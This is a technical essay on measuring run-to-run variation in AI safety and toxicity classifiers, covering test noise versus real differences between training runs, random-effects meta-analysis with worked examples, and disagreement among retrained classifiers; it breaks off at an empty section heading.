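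### An example with 1,000 harmful prompts

Suppose a developer trains a guard model many times and tests every run on the same 1,000 harmful prompts. Every run misses the same 30 prompts and catches the same 910. Each of the remaining 60 prompts gets past one run in five.

| Prompts | Share of runs that miss each, e | e(1 − e) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 9.6 |
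| 910 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average run misses 30 + 12 = 42 of the 1,000 prompts, or 4.2%. If errors are independent, the variance of the miss rate between runs is 9.6/1,000², so the standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points. The usual error bar comes from the binomial formula, which treats every prompt as having the same 4.2% chance of a miss. That formula gives a variance of 0.042 × 0.958/1,000, so the standard deviation is 0.63 points, about twice as large.

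Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The 0.31 is the one for judging whether runs differ, because it describes how far runs of equal quality would spread on these 1,000 prompts. The 0.63 describes how much one run's miss rate would vary across sets of 1,000 prompts from the same source, so it should be reported with any claim about how well one checkpoint handles such prompts.

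Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to split the total variance into prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang counts the training seed as one possible source of prediction noise. In this example, the binomial variance of 0.40 squared percentage points is made up of 0.10 from differences between runs and 0.31 from the choice of prompts, with a small discrepancy from rounding. Retraining the classifier and repeating the same test measures only the 0.10. The US standards agency NIST also estimates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions separately from "generalized accuracy".

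Data noise doesn't matter if the developer cares only about the specific items in the test. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are published in advance. A list of known jailbreaks that every new copy has to block is similar. If a copy's output is deterministic, its result on the list is exact, but the result doesn't show whether the copy will block new jailbreaks.

Using the binomial figure to compare runs can hide real differences. Suppose the runs in the example had an observed standard deviation of 0.50 points. Because this is less than the binomial figure of 0.63, the developer might attribute all of it to test noise. The correct calculation subtracts the test-noise variance, 0.096, from the observed variance, 0.250. This leaves 0.154, or a real standard deviation of 0.39 points. Five runs would not be enough to establish that the runs really differ, since the 95% interval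 for the observed standard deviation would extend down to 0.30, below the 0.31 that test noise alone would produce. With ten runs, it would extend down only to 0.34, just above that level.

Jordan also derives a shortcut that needs only one run. It applies to two-class problems in which the runs are jointly calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the inputs that 30% of runs flag are harmful. If there are no real differences between runs, the variance of their scores is about the error rate divided by 2n. On 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the shortcut's squared error was about 1/70 of the binomial formula's. The shortcut is for overall error on a test with both classes. Applied to the 4.2% miss rate on harmful prompts alone, it would give a standard deviation of 0.46 points instead of the correct 0.31.

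### Where the reassuring result fails

Short training is the simplest exception. After 4 epochs, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points, while independent errors alone would have produced only 0.22. Jordan estimates that real differences in quality had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so they accounted for most of the variation.

Unstable fine-tuning has a similar effect. Jordan fine-tuned the smaller and larger versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

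| Model | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Most of the observed spread between BERT-base runs is test noise. The 15% of runs that scored best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on test data. For BERT-large, nearly all the variation reflects real differences between runs, so training several copies and keeping the best can produce a better model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, can also make training unstable. On CIFAR-10, doubling the best learning rate increased the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated between-run variance rose fivefold.

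Jordan considers the remaining exception, when the test data differ from the training data, more important. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested each on five sets of images. The estimated real standard deviation between runs was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own validation images and 0.071 on a newer set meant to match them. It was 0.179, 0.181 and 0.257 on three sets of deliberately different images, with the highest value on sketches. These numbers are all small, but the variance on sketches is 57 times that on the validation images.

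Jordan doesn't settle on a cause, but cites a theory that starting weights matter more for inputs outside the range of the training data. In Yang and Park's city-geometry experiment, the large differences between runs likewise appeared on unfamiliar questions.

A run that is better on one kind of unfamiliar input is not necessarily better on another. Across Jordan's ImageNet runs, accuracy on one test set explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on another for every pair of sets but one. The exception was a pair that both contain many sketches, where it explained 14%. If the same is true of attacks, a run that is better at catching one family of jailbreaks may be no better at catching the next.

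### Which exceptions apply to safety classifiers

Safety classifiers can meet all three conditions. Developers often fine-tune them on a small dataset for only a few epochs. Their inputs also shift after deployment, because attackers look for prompts unlike the training examples and new users bring new subjects and ways of writing. Good tuning can address instability and short training, but the developer has little control over what people send.

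The best direct evidence comes from Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained guard models with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using eight recipes with 9 to 15 runs each. The seed set the data order and the starting weights of any added parts. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts. They tested the models on prompts from Aegis 2.0, which was the training source, and from three other collections.

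Their published averages aren't enough to calculate the full correction, but they are enough to set an upper limit on test noise. Since e(1 − e) can't exceed 0.25, independent errors can't give a simple rate a standard deviation above 1/(2√n). Any larger spread must include real differences between runs. The last column below applies this limit, adjusted for balanced accuracy where necessary.

| Test prompts | Measure | Standard deviation between runs, across recipes | Most that test noise could produce |
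|---|---|---|---|
| 1,709 from Aegis 2.0 | Balanced accuracy | 0.4 to 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 15,000 from WildJailbreak (synthetic attacks and ordinary requests) | Balanced accuracy | 1.5 to 3.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 10,165 from ToxicChat (real user prompts) | Balanced accuracy | 2.0 to 6.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 15,000 from OR-Bench (harmless but harmful-looking) | False alarm rate | 8.8 to 19.6 points | 0.4 points |

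On familiar prompts, Jordan's reassuring result holds if the training is well tuned. The recipe with the standard deviation of 2.0 points used LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. When Alderete and colleagues cut its learning rate to a quarter, the standard deviation fell to 0.65 points. The error rate was 15.6%, for which Jordan's shortcut predicts a standard deviation of 0.67 points among runs of equal quality. Training all the weights at a similarly tuned learning rate gave 0.6, against a prediction of 0.68. No one has checked the calibration assumption for these models, so the close match is encouraging but not conclusive.

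On unfamiliar prompts, most of the variation between runs is real. The spread in balanced accuracy was larger on ToxicChat than on Aegis for all eight recipes, and larger on WildJailbreak for seven of them, even though both have far more prompts than Aegis and therefore less noise. The steadiest recipe on Aegis had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on that test, but 3.0 on WildJailbreak and 3.8 on ToxicChat. On OR-Bench, its runs flagged an average of 27.1% of the harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Two runs with almost the same score on Aegis could therefore have false alarm rates of 18% and 36% on OR-Bench.

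The OR-Bench figures look especially large partly because they count only one kind of error. A run that flags more of everything catches more harmful prompts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy may hardly change. *TRACE* (2026) shows this in another safety detector, which its developers trained with three seeds that also changed how they split the data. In two sets of tests, the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.1 points for the chance that a harmful text scored above a harmless one, but 1.0 to 2.8 points for the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The runs ranked texts about equally well but placed their scores differently around the threshold. The difference in false alarms still matters to anyone who deploys one of these runs at that threshold.

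The limit on test noise also helps interpret other published results. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with five seeds and found a variance of 12.83 on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 12.21 on MultiRC, a reading test, or standard deviations of 3.6 and 3.5 points. COPA's public validation set has only 100 questions, so if they used that set, test noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. MultiRC's has 4,848 answers to judge, which limits independent test noise to 0.7 points. Only the MultiRC result is therefore good evidence that the runs differed in quality.

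## Combining runs with the methods of meta-analysis

A developer who has trained a classifier several times with the same recipe usually wants to know the miss rate of a typical run and the range in which the next run's miss rate is likely to fall. Medical researchers have a similar problem when trials of one drug give different results. They combine the trials with meta-analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating the average effect and how much the true effect differs from trial to trial.

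*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses seven trials of vortioxetine, an antidepressant. On a 60-point depression scale, patients on the drug improved by an average of 3.57 points more than those on a placebo. The 95% interval for this average over trials was 2.17 to 4.97, but the predicted effect in a new, similar trial ranged from an 8.1-point improvement to a 0.94-point worsening relative to placebo. A developer about to retrain a classifier needs the second kind of range, because retraining produces a single new run.

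### Runs as studies

| Meta-analysis of a drug | Repeated training of a classifier |
|---|---|
| Trial | Run |
| Effect of the drug | Miss rate |
| Patients in the trial | Test prompts |
| Sampling error | Test noise |
| Variance of the true effects | Between-run variance |
| New trial | Next run of the recipe |

Training runs fit one assumption of meta-analysis better than clinical trials do. The usual model treats the true effects as random draws from one distribution. This is doubtful for trials that differ in country, dose and patients, but it holds for runs that share a training recipe and differ only in their seeds. Even so, applying meta-analysis to repeated training of safety classifiers is a proposal, not established practice.

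Let y_i be the measured result of run i, and v_i the variance of its test noise. The common-effect model assumes that every run has the same true result, μ, so that only test noise, e_i, separates them:

y_i = μ + e_i

The random-effects model adds a term, u_i, for the distance between a run's true result and the recipe's average:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

The variance of u_i is the between-run variance, τ². The common-effect model is the special case in which τ² is zero, and a developer has no reason to assume that in advance.

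Cochran's Q compares the spread of the results with their test noise. Each run has a weight w_i = 1/v_i, and ȳ is the weighted average of the results:

Q = sum of w_i(y_i − ȳ)²

If k runs are equally good, Q averages about k − 1. DerSimonian and Laird's estimator, from 1986, turns any excess into an estimate of the between-run variance, and Higgins and Thompson's I squared, from 2002, expresses it as a share of the total. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, give both formulas:

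τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [sum of w_i − (sum of w_i²)/(sum of w_i)]

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q

Both become zero if Q is below k − 1. When the runs have similar test noise, a simpler version needs no weights. With s² as the ordinary variance of the k results and v̄ as the average of the v_i:

τ² = s² − v̄  and  I² = τ²/s²

The prediction interval combines the between-run variance with the uncertainty about the average. SE is the standard error of the estimated average, and t is a multiplier from the t distribution, which is larger when there are fewer runs:

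prediction interval = estimated average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

More runs reduce SE but not τ². With enough runs, the interval for the average can therefore become as narrow as the developer wants, but the prediction interval can't become narrower than the real variation between runs.

### Five runs, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a guard model five times and tests each run on a separate set of 1,000 harmful prompts. The runs miss 20, 26, 31, 38 and 55 prompts.

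Miss rates near zero are awkward to average because they can rise much further than they can fall. The usual remedy is to convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of misses to catches. On that scale, the variance of the test noise is about 1/misses + 1/catches.

| Misses | Miss rate | Log-odds, y | Test-noise variance, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | −3.892 | 0.0510 |
| 26 | 2.6% | −3.623 | 0.0395 |
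| 31 | 3.1% | −3.442 | 0.0333 |
| 38 | 3.8% | −3.231 | 0.0274 |
| 55 | 5.5% | −2.844 | 0.0192 |
| **Average** | 3.4% | −3.407 | 0.0341 |

The five log-odds have a variance of 0.158. Subtracting the average test noise of 0.034 leaves a between-run variance of 0.124, so I² is 0.124/0.158, or 78%. The standard deviation of the runs' true log-odds, τ, is 0.35.

The standard error of the average is √(0.158/5) = 0.178. With five runs, the t distribution has 4 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.776, so the 95% interval for the average runs from −3.900 to −2.913. Converted back to rates, the average is 3.2%, with an interval from 2.0% to 5.1%. This average is slightly below the raw average of 3.4% because it estimates the miss rate of the median run, while the few runs with high rates have more influence on the raw average.

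The standard deviation for a new run is √(0.124 + 0.0316) = 0.394. Going 2.776 standard deviations either side of the mean gives a range from −4.500 to −2.313 on the logit scale, or from 1.1% to 9.0%. The next run could therefore miss far more than the worst of the five did.

The common-effect model assumes that every run has the same true miss rate, which it estimates at 3.6%, with an interval from 3.1% to 4.2%. Its average is higher because runs with more misses have less test noise on the log-odds scale, so the worst run gets 2.7 times the weight of the best. The data clearly contradict the model. Q is 21.1, but it would average 4 if the runs were equal, and the probability of a value at least this large would be about 0.0003.

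The prediction interval depends on several conventions, and Mátrai and colleagues found that common statistics programs use different defaults. The interval that Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter introduced in 2009 uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which Mátrai and colleagues say has no convincing theoretical basis. The R package metafor uses the normal distribution by default. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review that pools small proportions, adds and subtracts 2τ.

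| Convention | Average | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, t with 4 degrees of freedom | 3.2% | 1.1% to 9.0% |
| Unweighted, t with 3 degrees of freedom | 3.2% | 0.9% to 10.4% |
| Unweighted, normal distribution | 3.2% | 1.5% to 6.7% |
| Average ± 2τ | 3.2% | 1.6% to 6.3% |
| DerSimonian–Laird weights, t with 3 degrees of freedom | 3.3% | 0.9% to 11.1% |
| Raw miss rates, unweighted, t with 4 degrees of freedom | 3.4% | −0.4% to 7.2% |

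The DerSimonian–Laird weights (τ² = 0.134, I² = 81%) change the result only slightly, much less than the choice of multiplier does. The two narrowest intervals are calculated as if the developer knew τ exactly, which is hard to defend with five runs. The interval in the last row has an impossible lower limit, which is the practical reason to use log-odds.

Hartung and Knapp's standard error, a common refinement, uses the observed scatter of the results instead of the estimate of τ². With equal weights, it is the 0.178 used above. With the DerSimonian–Laird weights, it gives an interval for the average from 2.0% to 5.3%. A developer should pick the convention before seeing the results, because the upper limits in the table range from 6.3% to 11.1% and a developer who had already seen them could choose a convenient one.

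### I squared depends on the size of the test

Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues explain in *Basics of meta-analysis* that a high I² does not mean that runs differ a lot, although readers often interpret it that way. For example, if a treatment improves a score by 50 points on average, an I² of 50% is compatible with effects that vary from 40 to 60 points or from 10 to 90, and a doctor wants to know which.

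I² is the ratio of real variation to total variation, so reducing the test noise raises it even if the runs stay the same. In the five-run example, τ² is 0.124 whatever the size of the test. I² is 78% with the example's 1,000 prompts per run, but it would be about 27% with 100 prompts and 97% with 10,000.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed the same effect with 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated larger versions of the trials without changing the underlying variation between them. As the trials grew to 64 times their original size, I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0%, while the estimates of τ² moved between 0.008 and 0.028, mostly by chance.

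A large automated test can therefore make a very consistent recipe look erratic. If τ were only 0.05, nearly all runs would have true miss rates between 2.9% and 3.5%, but with 100,000 prompts per run, I² would be 89%, higher than for the five runs above. A handbook that Rücker and colleagues quote calls an I² of 75% to 100% "considerable heterogeneity", but *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of recent methods, finds no theoretical justification for fixed thresholds.

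Small tests cause the opposite mistake. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* warns that an I² of 0% from small trials may only mean that sampling error has hidden the differences between them. An I² of 0% across runs of a guard model tested on 100 prompts could be misleading for the same reason. Developers who report I² should also report τ, preferably converted into a range of miss rates.

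### What a handful of runs can support

The main weakness of the five-run result is the small number of runs. If we treat the test noise as equal across runs, the 95% interval for τ², with 4 degrees of freedom, is about 0.02 to 1.27. Most runs of the recipe would have true miss rates between 2.4% and 4.3% at the lower end of that interval, and between 0.4% and 24% at the upper end. The corresponding interval for I² is 40% to 97%.

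The estimate is even worse with fewer runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives a simulated example in which the estimated variance between three models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to treat their results as essentially descriptive. The same advice would suit a developer with three runs, who can list the three miss rates but should not rely much on a τ² calculated from them.

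I² is also biased when there are few studies. Von Hippel (2015) reports in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* that, with seven studies, I² is on average 12 percentage points too high when there is no real variation, and can be on average 28 points too low when 80% of the variation is real. I² from a small set of runs will therefore tend to make a steady recipe look more variable than it is and an erratic one look less variable.

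A 95% prediction interval should contain the true result of the next run 95% of the time, averaged over all the occasions on which someone might calculate one, but the standard formula achieves this only with plenty of data. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2021), in their paper on *pimeta*, an R package for calculating prediction intervals, report that the formula was accurate in simulations with more than 25 studies and an I² of at least 42%. Their alternative, which draws thousands of plausible values of τ² and simulates a new study from each, was accurate with as few as three studies and an I² as low as 7%.

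Mátrai and colleagues confirmed that this alternative covers 95% of the true effects on average, but found that individual intervals rarely cover close to 95%. In simulations with five studies and an I² of about 71%, close to the five-run example, 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. So a developer with five runs will probably get an interval that is too wide but could get one that is far too narrow, and can't tell from the data which has happened.

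The formulas also assume that runs' true log-odds follow a normal distribution. In the simulations, average coverage changed little when the true effects came from a skewed or two-peaked distribution. However, a recipe that occasionally fails may not fail in any of five runs.

*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers also report the share of comparable studies they expect to show a meaningful benefit or harm. The equivalent for a recipe is the share of future runs whose miss rate would exceed the developer's limit. This share is easier to use in a decision than an interval, but it relies on the same uncertain estimate of τ².

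### Runs with no misses

Log-odds can't be computed for a run that misses nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts. If the best of the five runs had missed no prompts instead of 20, the raw average would fall only from 3.4% to 3.0%, but with the 0.5 correction the pooled average would fall from 3.2% to 1.6%, and τ² would rise from 0.124 to about 3.4. The pooled average also depends heavily on the constant chosen, which has nothing to do with the classifier. Adding 0.1 to the zero count instead of 0.5 would lower the average to 1.1%.

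Another option is to change the scale. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) pooled accuracy figures for programs that classify tweets as positive or negative. Some accuracies were close to 100%, where log-odds become unstable, so the paper used the double arcsine transformation, which is defined at 0% and 100%.

A binomial mixed model avoids the problem more directly by modelling the counts themselves. If run i misses some of its n_i prompts, the model is

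misses_i ~ Binomial(n_i, p_i)

log-odds of p_i = μ + u_i

where u_i again has variance τ². A zero count needs no correction, since the model only has to calculate how likely it is. A run with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of missing none of 1,000 prompts, and a run with a rate of 1% has a 0.004% chance. The zero therefore counts as good evidence that the run's rate is low, but not as evidence for any particular tiny value.

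Standard statistics software can fit such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a Bayesian framework for them. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing which values of τ are plausible before seeing the data. With five runs, the prior will noticeably affect the result, so a developer should report the prior and repeat the analysis with at least one other. If none of the runs misses anything, no model can estimate how much they differ, and the developer needs a harder test.

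### Runs tested on the same prompts

Each of the five runs above had its own prompts, but experimenters nearly always reuse the same prompts across runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), for example, put the same 876 harmful prompts to each language model under 20 sampling settings. Reusing prompts makes comparisons fairer, but it breaks the assumption that the studies in a meta-analysis are independent.

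When runs are tested on the same prompts, the usual formula for v_i overstates the test noise between runs. In the previous section's example, with an average of 42 misses in 1,000 prompts, the formula gave a variance of 0.40 squared percentage points instead of 0.10.

Using 0.40 in the formula for Q makes Q much too small. Five equally good runs would produce a Q of about 1, when it should be about 4. If the runs really differed, with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, Q would average about 4, which is what a researcher expects from runs that don't differ, so the estimate of τ² would often be zero.

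By contrast, treating five runs on the same 1,000 prompts as 5,000 separate tests makes the standard error of the average too small. It gives 0.28 points, but the standard error for a claim about new prompts should be at least 0.57 points. Training more runs doesn't correct for an unusually easy or hard set of prompts.

If the five runs in the worked example had shared their prompts, the correct τ² estimate would lie between 0.124 and 0.158, depending on how many misses the runs had in common. To calculate it, the developer would need each run's result on each prompt, not just the five totals.

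One repair is to tell the meta-analysis how the results are related. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) had several estimates that shared a control group, so its analysis included their covariances as well as their variances. For two runs tested on the same n prompts, the covariance of their miss rates is

(share of prompts both miss − product of their miss rates) / n

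Copies A and B from the first section each missed 40 of 1,000 prompts, with 25 in common. The covariance of their miss rates is (0.025 − 0.0016)/1,000, which gives a correlation of 0.61. The difference between their miss counts then has a standard deviation of 5.5 prompts, which matches the figure calculated from their 30 disagreements. Treating the copies as independent would have given 8.8.

The more complete repair is a crossed model, which has a term for the run and a term for the prompt:

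log-odds that run r misses prompt i = μ + u_r + b_i

The variance of u_r is τ². The b_i terms capture how hard each prompt is, so a prompt that nearly every run misses no longer counts as separate noise in each run. A researcher can fit this model in the R package lme4 with the formula `miss ~ 1 + (1 | run) + (1 | prompt)` and the binomial family.

If a refusing model answers each prompt several times, the analysis can include a third term for prompts on which one run is unusually weak. A guard model that always gives the same answer to a prompt provides only one result per run and prompt, so the analysis can't separate this weakness from the remaining noise. If many prompts share an attack template or a harmful request, the template or request needs its own term too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* estimated both effects for each of its models.

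When every run has a result on every prompt, a simpler calculation works directly on the misses, scored as 1 or 0. It compares mean squares, the averages that analysis of variance uses to measure spread:

τ² = (mean square for runs − residual mean square) / number of prompts

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares the scores of seven AI providers' models on the same company calls, notes that in such a balanced design this method gives the same answer as REML, the standard technique for fitting mixed models. For a plain miss rate on shared prompts, the formula is also algebraically identical to Jordan's estimator from the previous section, although the two approaches come from different fields. The crossed model has the advantage of handling missing results and extra terms.

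### Several test sets

A single test set can't show whether a weak run is weak in general or only on that kind of prompt. With several sets, the model becomes

log-odds of a miss = μ + run + test set + run × test set + prompt

The run term measures how much better or worse a run is across all the sets. The test-set term measures how hard a set is across all the runs, and the interaction measures how much a run's strengths depend on the set. Each prompt belongs to only one set, so prompts are nested within sets. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses nearly the same structure for search systems, with queries nested within datasets. It uses a mixed model rather than analysis of variance because its datasets have very different numbers of queries.

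With equal-sized sets, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. In this hypothetical example, four runs face the same three sets of prompts:

| | Direct requests | Role-play attacks | Encoded text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 3% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| **Run 2** | 3% | 4% | 14% | 7% |
| **Run 3** | 7% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| **Run 4** | 7% | 12% | 17% | 12% |
| **Average** | 5% | 9% | 13% | 9% |

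The mean squares are 18 for runs, 64 for test sets and 6 for the interaction, in squared percentage points. Suppose the test noise, estimated from the results on individual prompts, is 1.

| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Run | (18 − 6)/3 sets | 4.0 |
| Test set | (64 − 6)/4 runs | 14.5 |
| Run × test set | 6 − 1 | 5.0 |
| Test noise | assumed | 1.0 |

Differences between test sets account for most of the variance, but they affect all the runs equally and so don't affect the choice between them. On any one set, the true rates of different runs have a variance of 4 + 5 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points. Only 4 of that 9 carries over from one set to another, so the correlation between a run's true rates on two sets is 4/9, or 0.44. Runs 1 and 2 have the same average but opposite weaknesses, and a developer who tested only on role-play attacks would have wrongly concluded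 that run 2 was the best overall.

For Jordan's image classifiers on unfamiliar images, nearly all the real variation came from interaction. If safety classifiers behave the same way, an estimate of τ² from one attack set will not apply to the next, even if it is based on many runs.

Three test sets give a poor estimate of the variance between sets, for the same reason that three runs give a poor estimate of τ². Like single prompts, the sets may be a sample of possible attacks or the specific ones that matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats test items as random, because its conclusions are meant to cover items that might have been drawn, and models as fixed, because researchers choose them on purpose. If a developer has chosen three known attack families to guard against, estimating a separate average for each makes more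 sense.

### Precedents in AI research

No published safety study appears to have pooled repeated training runs in a random-effects meta-analysis and reported a prediction interval for the next run. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that hierarchical models, the broader family that includes random-effects meta-analysis, are largely absent from AI evaluation, although they are well established in other sciences.

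The closest precedent is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which trained 150 refusing models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two rounds of safety training per run. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The intervals are wide even with 150 models, at 12% to 70% for the dataset and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run.

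*RefusalBench* (2026), which compares how often different companies' models refuse biology questions, considered random effects but instead used clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between answers to the same prompt. It rejected random effects because prompts explained only 2.2% of the variance in outcomes. However, its between-prompt variance of 0.405 on the log-odds scale is about 11% of the total by the usual convention for logistic models, so prompts may matter more than the 2.2% figure suggests. Clustering by prompt is reasonable for comparing the particular models tested, but it is not enough to support a claim about a recipe because it does not account for variation between runs.

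Outside safety, *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) comes close to treating runs as studies. It analyses 64,380 attempts at programming tasks by 126 configurations of AI agents. It treats each configuration as one study in a DerSimonian–Laird meta-analysis, to separate differences between configurations from patterns within them. But the configurations differ in software and language model, not only in seed.

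Rohde and colleagues applied a three-level meta-analysis to 195 accuracy figures from 20 publications. The average accuracy was 80%, with an interval from 75% to 85%. About 71% of the variance was between publications and 29% within them. They do not give a prediction interval for the basic model, but their variances imply that a new result from a new publication could fall between about 49% and 98%.

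## How much guard models and toxicity classifiers vary

The fullest early evidence on seeds comes from Gomez and colleagues, who retrained two toxicity classifiers, the kind of model platforms use to find abusive posts. They started with eight classifiers, each downloaded more than 3,000 times from Hugging Face, and took the two most accurate as reference models. They then fine-tuned many new copies of each type, changing only the seed that set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training data.

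| | ToxiGen classifier | Jigsaw classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | 355 million | 124 million |
| **Training data** | 4,601 statements, many of them toxic without using slurs | 100,000 online comments |
| **Runs trained** | 40 | 20 |
| **Runs kept** | 35 | 16 |
| **Pairwise disagreement** | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| **Texts with any disagreement** | 34.2% | 23.9% |

The study was about copies that a company could equally well have deployed, so the researchers discarded any copy that was clearly worse than the reference model. They kept a copy only if its training error was lower than the reference model's or exceeded it by no more than a small margin. The margin comes from a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, and depends on the reference model's error, the size of the dataset and a chosen confidence level. They used 95%, the strictest of the three levels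 they tried.

Keeping all 40 ToxiGen runs would have changed little. On DynaHate, a collection of posts designed to fool classifiers, the share of texts with any disagreement would have risen from 34.1% to 35.1%. Discarding weak runs mattered more for the Jigsaw classifier. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, keeping all 20 runs would have raised the share from 26.6% to 31.6%. Discarding weak runs makes sense for a study of equally good models, but a developer judging a training recipe should count them.

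### What the 34% means

The last two rows of the table answer different questions. Pairwise disagreement is the average share of texts on which two runs give different labels. The share with any disagreement, which Gomez and colleagues call arbitrariness, counts a text if even one run differs from the rest. If a share p of all possible runs would flag a text, the chance that at least one of k runs disagrees with the others is

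1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If each training run independently flags a text with probability p, two runs will disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). The chance of any disagreement grows with the number of runs, even though the text and training recipe stay the same.

| Share of runs that flag the text | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 35 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
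| **1 in 20** | 10% | 23% | 40% | 83% |
| **1 in 5** | 32% | 67% | 89% | 99.96% |
| **1 in 2** | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | 100% |

If a classifier flags a text in one run out of five on average, a set of 5 runs will give mixed results 67% of the time, and a set of 35 almost always will. Even if it flags the text in only one run out of a hundred, 35 runs have a 30% chance of giving mixed results.

For a text from these collections, retraining the classifier once has about an 8% chance of changing the decision. This is the pairwise disagreement, not the 34%. Since there are only two labels, one of the two runs must be right whenever they disagree. If they are equally accurate, about half of the changed decisions correct an error and half introduce one.

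The number of runs also distorts the comparison between the two classifiers. The ToxiGen classifier looks 43% more erratic by the share of inputs with any disagreement, but it had 35 runs and the other classifier had 16. It is only 20% more erratic by pairwise disagreement.

Gomez and colleagues calculate that, on a typical disputed text, about 14% of the ToxiGen runs gave one label and 86% the other, a split of about 5 to 30. This is much more lopsided than their comparison with a judge flipping a coin suggests. If every run had labeled each of the disputed 34% of texts at random, with equal odds, any two runs would have disagreed on 17% of all texts, twice the measured share.

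The share of items on which any runs disagree is still useful, because a person whose post a platform removed may want to know whether any other copy of the classifier would have left it up. But the share means little without the number of runs, and comparing two training recipes fairly requires the same number of runs for each.

Jordan's formula for independent errors simplifies to pairwise disagreement divided by 2n, which is the variance in accuracy among equally good runs tested on n texts. The 40 ToxiGen runs scored between 83.4% and 86.8% on ToxiGen's test texts, with pairwise disagreement of 6.8%. The published error bars imply that the test had roughly 780 texts, so the formula gives a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.66 points. Forty equally good runs would typically span nearly 3 points, so most of the 3.4-point range is probably test noise.

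Runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. The ToxiGen reference model labelled only 58% of the DynaHate texts correctly. Any two of the new copies disagreed on only 8.4% of the texts. If the new copies were about as accurate as the reference model, each would have mislabelled about 42% of the texts, and any two would share about nine-tenths of their errors.

### Which texts the runs dispute

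The share of texts with any disagreement between runs also depended on which group the text was about. Among the ToxiGen runs, it was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% for texts that attacked women or men. The gap was wider among the Jigsaw runs, where the share for racist texts was about twice that for texts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues regard such differences as discrimination, because some groups get more arbitrary decisions than others. Each comparison uses the same set of runs, so the number of runs doesn't explain the gaps. The classifiers may be weaker on texts about some groups, or the collections may contain more borderline texts about those groups. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

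The researchers also used two more datasets, Measuring Hate Speech and WikiDetox, to check whether the runs disagreed on the same texts as people do. They called a text clear if all its annotators gave it the same label. The runs disagreed more often on unclear texts, even though the training data didn't indicate where annotators differed. But they also disagreed on many clear texts, so human uncertainty can't fully explain the variation between runs.

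A text counts as "clear" only if all its annotators agreed. Having more annotators makes a dissent more likely, just as having more runs does. Some texts in Measuring Hate Speech had only one annotator, so they counted as clear automatically. WikiDetox is the better test because every text had at least eight annotators. It also shows how much training on a dataset helps. The Jigsaw classifier, whose training data included WikiDetox, had a pairwise disagreement of 1.3% there, compared with 6.3% for the ToxiGen classifier.

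### Gaps between groups

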